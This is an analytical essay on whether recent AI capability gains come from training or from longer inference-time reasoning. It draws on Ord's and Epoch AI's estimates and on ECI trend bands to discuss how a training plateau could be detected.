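Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, tried to separate the two contributions with public data. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Ord assumed, probably correctly, that the reasoning model's training started from the earlier model.

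Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and used the line to estimate what it would have scored with only as many tokens as the older model used. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to training, and the remaining gain, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score, to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain from training, at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
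|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

It matters whether progress comes from training or from longer reasoning, because a company pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord estimated that the extra training for early reasoning models cost about 1% as much as the original training. The longest reasoning on MATH Level 5 used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. If progress came mainly from longer reasoning, the best AI would become steadily more expensive to use.

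The evidence covers one pair of models from one company. A straight line also fits poorly near 0% or 100%, although Ord found that training still accounted for the smaller part of the improvement when he used S-shaped curves. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from a better model than he assumed, reinforcement learning would account for even less of the improvement.

In his follow-up later that month, Ord used the two charts that OpenAI had published with o1 to ask how much further reinforcement learning could go. On the AIME mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later chart showed the score rising from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3. Ord concluded that reinforcement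 learning compute needs about twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute to produce the same gain.

He then worked out how much reinforcement learning compute would have to grow to match the gain from a whole generation. Earlier estimates equated the usual hundredfold increase in pretraining compute with about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, which is a millionfold increase.

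Ord thought companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning by about that much while at most doubling the total cost of training, because it had started from so little. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another tenfold increase from there would make training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

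The millionfold figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If reinforcement learning needed only one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference compute, the figure would be about 30,000 instead of a million. Ord had to estimate the ratio from a few charts of results on one mathematics competition, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the axes of its o1 charts. He also assumed that companies would keep training in much the same way, but Khatri and colleagues found that better methods can raise the level at which reinforcement learning flattens out.

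Progress over the next year was faster than Ord's essays suggested. The record on the ECI rose from about 150 points in October 2025 to 174 in November 2026, as large a gain as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This doesn't refute Ord's analysis of where the earlier gains came from, since GPT-6 Astra had a much larger training run and Ord always expected inference compute to keep helping. But longer reasoning doesn't easily explain GPT-6 Astra's long time horizon without written working.

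### Why other people split the gains differently

Two months before Ord, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used the same two Claude models and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. Epoch measured each gain by how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch's estimate for early reasoning models in general was around ten times, though anything from 1 to 100 was possible.

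On this scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved about half its gain with extended reasoning switched off. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold each from training and longer reasoning.

Even with extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Epoch and Ord disagree partly because Epoch attributed the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord attributed it to inference. Epoch also warned that its estimates were highly uncertain, partly because they did not include other improvements in training.

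A more basic difficulty is that the contributions of training and longer reasoning aren't separate, because training teaches a model how to use long reasoning. In Ord's figures for MATH Level 5, the total gain was 34 points. Suppose the older model would have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, because it hadn't been trained to use them. If you add the training first, training is credited with 6 points and longer reasoning with 28. If you add the longer reasoning first, training is credited with all 34.

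Neither order is the correct one, and averaging them gives training 20 points and longer reasoning 14. In practice, the older model could make some use of extra computation, for instance by answering many times and choosing the most common answer. That would shift some credit back to inference. Ord's order suits his question about the cost of each answer. It is less suitable for deciding whether training still improves models, because the extra tokens would have been nearly useless without the training.

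Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises another objection, that models use more tokens partly because they now do bigger jobs, which also take people longer. The post proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose one model finishes a $100 job for $5 and its successor finishes a $400 job for $20. The successor uses four times as much computation, but both cost 5% of the human price, and companies could repeat that step many times. If the successor instead cost $200, its share would be 50%, and another tenfold rise would make the model more expensive than a person.

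The post illustrates its argument with invented data, not measurements. Its author suspected that most progress in 2025 didn't require spending a larger share of what a human would cost for the same work, but that the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than their time horizon.

That check would allow the computation a model uses on its longest tasks to grow roughly sevenfold a year without costing a larger share of what people charge for those tasks. Epoch AI noted that, when it launched the ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, which is a sevenfold increase.

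Gains from inference compute can also become gains from training. A company can let a model reason at length, keep the correct answers, and train the next model to reach them with less reasoning. The price of a given level of performance is also falling faster than it has for any other transformative technology, according to research that Stewart (2026) summarised in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins could explain some of that fall, but it still shows that an expensive way of using a model can become cheaper.

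Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient have the same problem. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, someone objected that newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The person who replied said that newer models are also more likely to use any other good idea, and that this is what progress in methods looks like, but conceded that comparing models that use very different amounts of inference compute may be improper.

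### Results that would point to a plateau

Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that training had stopped paying off. Outsiders can see only part of each.

| What to examine | Result that would suggest a plateau | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text, which the model never saw in training | Clearly above the forecast from smaller runs | Mostly open models |
| Base models of different sizes, after the same further training | The larger one is no better at fixed inference compute | Different sizes of open model; products that may differ in other ways |
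| Reinforcement learning curves | They level off under new methods and with new problems | Experiments on small models; selected company charts |
| Spending | Companies move money from training to running models | Rough estimates of total budgets |

A loss higher than forecast would be evidence about pretraining only. A software bug or bad data could also cause one disappointing run, so the result would have to recur, preferably at more than one company. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss before the model finished training, so its staff should be able to tell when a later model misses its forecast. The public would probably hear about a miss through a leak, as happened with Orion, or not at all.

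Comparing base models is the most direct test of whether size still helps, because it measures what the models can do and not just their loss. The comparison should be run at equal tokens as well as at equal compute, for the reason given above. Outsiders can compare products from the same family, but the results are uncertain evidence. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, Terra 158.9 and Luna 156.2. If the three differ mainly in size, size was still helping in July 2026. But they may also differ in how long they reason or how OpenAI trained them.

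A levelling curve in reinforcement learning is weak evidence of a plateau until researchers have tried to raise it. The evidence would be convincing if several new methods, harder problems and a better base model all failed to improve performance further. Ord notes that companies often treat their training curves as confidential. Comparing released models instead overstates the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the comparison includes every other improvement made between them.

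Spending is useful evidence because it reflects what companies believe after seeing their unpublished results. But a company would spend heavily on inference even if training worked perfectly. The forum post *Scaling inference* cites an analysis by Epoch AI that leading companies will probably spend similar amounts on training and inference.

A little algebra shows why. Let T be spending on training and I spending on inference, and suppose, as Ord did, that 100 times as much training is worth 1,000 times as much inference. Capability then grows with

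3 log T + 2 log I

For any given level of capability, the total cost of training and inference, T + I, is lowest when T/I = 3/2, so the company should spend 60% of the money on training and 40% on inference. If more training stopped helping, the 3 in this ratio would fall towards zero, and nearly all the money should go to inference. A lasting shift in spending towards inference would therefore suggest that training is reaching a plateau, but a balanced budget would not.

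In 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest so far and credited the model to "big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning, among other things. Such bets can be mistakes, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to promote the model. But a company whose training curves had gone flat would have had little reason to pay for its largest run yet.

### How long would a stall take to show?

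Epoch AI's trend for the ECI allows a worked example. In the data of 1 September 2026, the latest record holder was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.48 on its release on 9 June. Epoch also published a band in which the next record-setting model should fall 90% of the time. To calculate it, Epoch fitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the data and combined the results:

F(x | t) = (1/500) Σ F_ν((x − a_d − b_d t)/s_d)

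This is the probability that a new record on date t is no higher than x. For each resampled version d, a_d and b_d are the intercept and slope of the line, and s_d measures how widely the records scatter around it. F_ν is the cumulative form of the Student t-distribution, a bell curve with wider tails than the normal distribution, used for small samples. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

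The lower edge of the range that Epoch's trend predicted for a new record holder reaches 162.49 on 17 September, 100 days after Fable 5's release. If no model had beaten Fable 5 by then, the record would have been lower than about 95% of the predicted values, so a complete stall would begin to look unusual after about three months.

A slowdown would take longer to detect. If the record had kept rising smoothly after June, but at 7 points a year instead of 14, the lower edge would catch up with it after about seven months, in mid-January 2027. The lower edge started 3.6 points below the record and rises by about 13 points a year, so it would close the gap at 6 points a year.

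Even the three-month rule is prone to false alarms. On 28 November 2024, the lower edge of Epoch's band was 136.8, just above o1-mini's record of 136.6. OpenAI released o1 less than three weeks later, and the record jumped by six points. On 23 October 2025, the edge was 150.4, just above GPT-5 Pro's record of 150.3, and the record stayed below the edge until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Epoch fitted the band to records up to June 2026, so nobody could have applied exactly this rule at the time. But with two false alarms in 21 months, it seems better to wait another month or two before concluding anything.

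Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra about a day later, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Epoch scored the two models at 164 and 166 respectively. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

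| Date in 2026 | Lower edge | Trend | Upper edge | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 158.9 | 162.0 | 166.9 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 3 September | 162.0 | 165.3 | 170.8 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 17 September | 162.5 | 165.8 | 171.5 | 166 (162.5 if progress had stalled) |
| 12 November | 164.5 | 168.0 | 174.1 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the old trend. Claude Fable 5.2 was six points above it, equal to about five months of progress at the earlier rate, and close to the upper edge of the band. One high score isn't enough to show that progress has sped up again, but in a plateau we would expect scores to fall below the trend.

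The later scores aren't perfectly comparable with the September band. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch calculates the index. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 in Lee's comparison but 166 in the October figures in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the new index depends on which number Epoch substitutes for a perfect score. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so a calculation in log-odds needs a slightly lower number. Using 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, and using 99.9% gives 6.9. The choice matters most for the strongest models, which have the most perfect scores. But a different choice would have to lower Fable 5.2's index score by more than nine points to put the model below the bottom of the band.

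### A rising index doesn't prove that the weights improved

The ECI measures what models achieve with whatever reasoning and tools they used in each test. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 were "pro" versions, which use more computation for each answer. If OpenAI built all five on the same underlying models as the standard versions, as it did with o3-pro, they show how much a company can raise the index without improving the weights.

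| Standard model | ECI | Pro version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, so a company whose training had just plateaued could stay on the trend for a while by selling a version that thinks for longer, and then by adding a better scaffold.

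The standard versions' scores rose by 11 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, so the pro versions don't account for most of the trend. But the standard versions didn't all reason for the same length of time either. In Epoch's December 2025 data, GPT-5's score is labeled "high" and GPT-5.2's is labeled "xhigh", a setting for even more reasoning.

Comparing the fast models in ChatGPT roughly limits the effect of longer reasoning. GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over the GPT-4o of two years earlier is equivalent to 7.5 points a year, compared with 14 for the record-setting reasoning models. If the fast models used similar amounts of computation, better weights alone were raising scores at about half the pace of the frontier. That happens to agree with Epoch's even split for the early reasoning models, but fast models also have to be cheap to run, and a company willing to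 run a larger model could have trained a better one.

A single index can also hide a plateau in one field. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score in Lee's comparison and a record 170 in mathematics, but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. If programming skill stopped improving while mathematics improved quickly, the overall score could keep rising.

### False alarms

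Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so scores on any fixed set of tests will level off even if models improve as fast as ever. Scores that level off near the maximum on an old benchmark are therefore not evidence of a plateau, but scores that stayed at 40% on a test with sound questions, despite many attempts to raise them, would be worth taking seriously.

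A company can also give a famous name to a fairly cheap model, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. We need evidence that a model had more training before we treat its disappointing release as a test of whether more training helps.

The strongest models may not be for sale. Epoch's record is a record only among the models it could test, which didn't include Claude Mythos Preview. Companies can hold a model back because it is dangerous, costs too much to run, or is needed for their own research. Two days before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was the company's first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety rules. OpenAI gave only some organisations access at first.

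Claude Fable 5.1 appeared 15 days before the lower edge of Epoch's band reached the old record. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent three more weeks on safety tests, and no other company had set a record, the index would have shown an unusual stall in September even though two better models already existed.

AI companies can check for a plateau before they release a model. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from internal and public benchmarks, and can include models it hasn't released. Its staff could therefore notice a real plateau, or rule out a false one, well before anyone who has to wait for a product launch.
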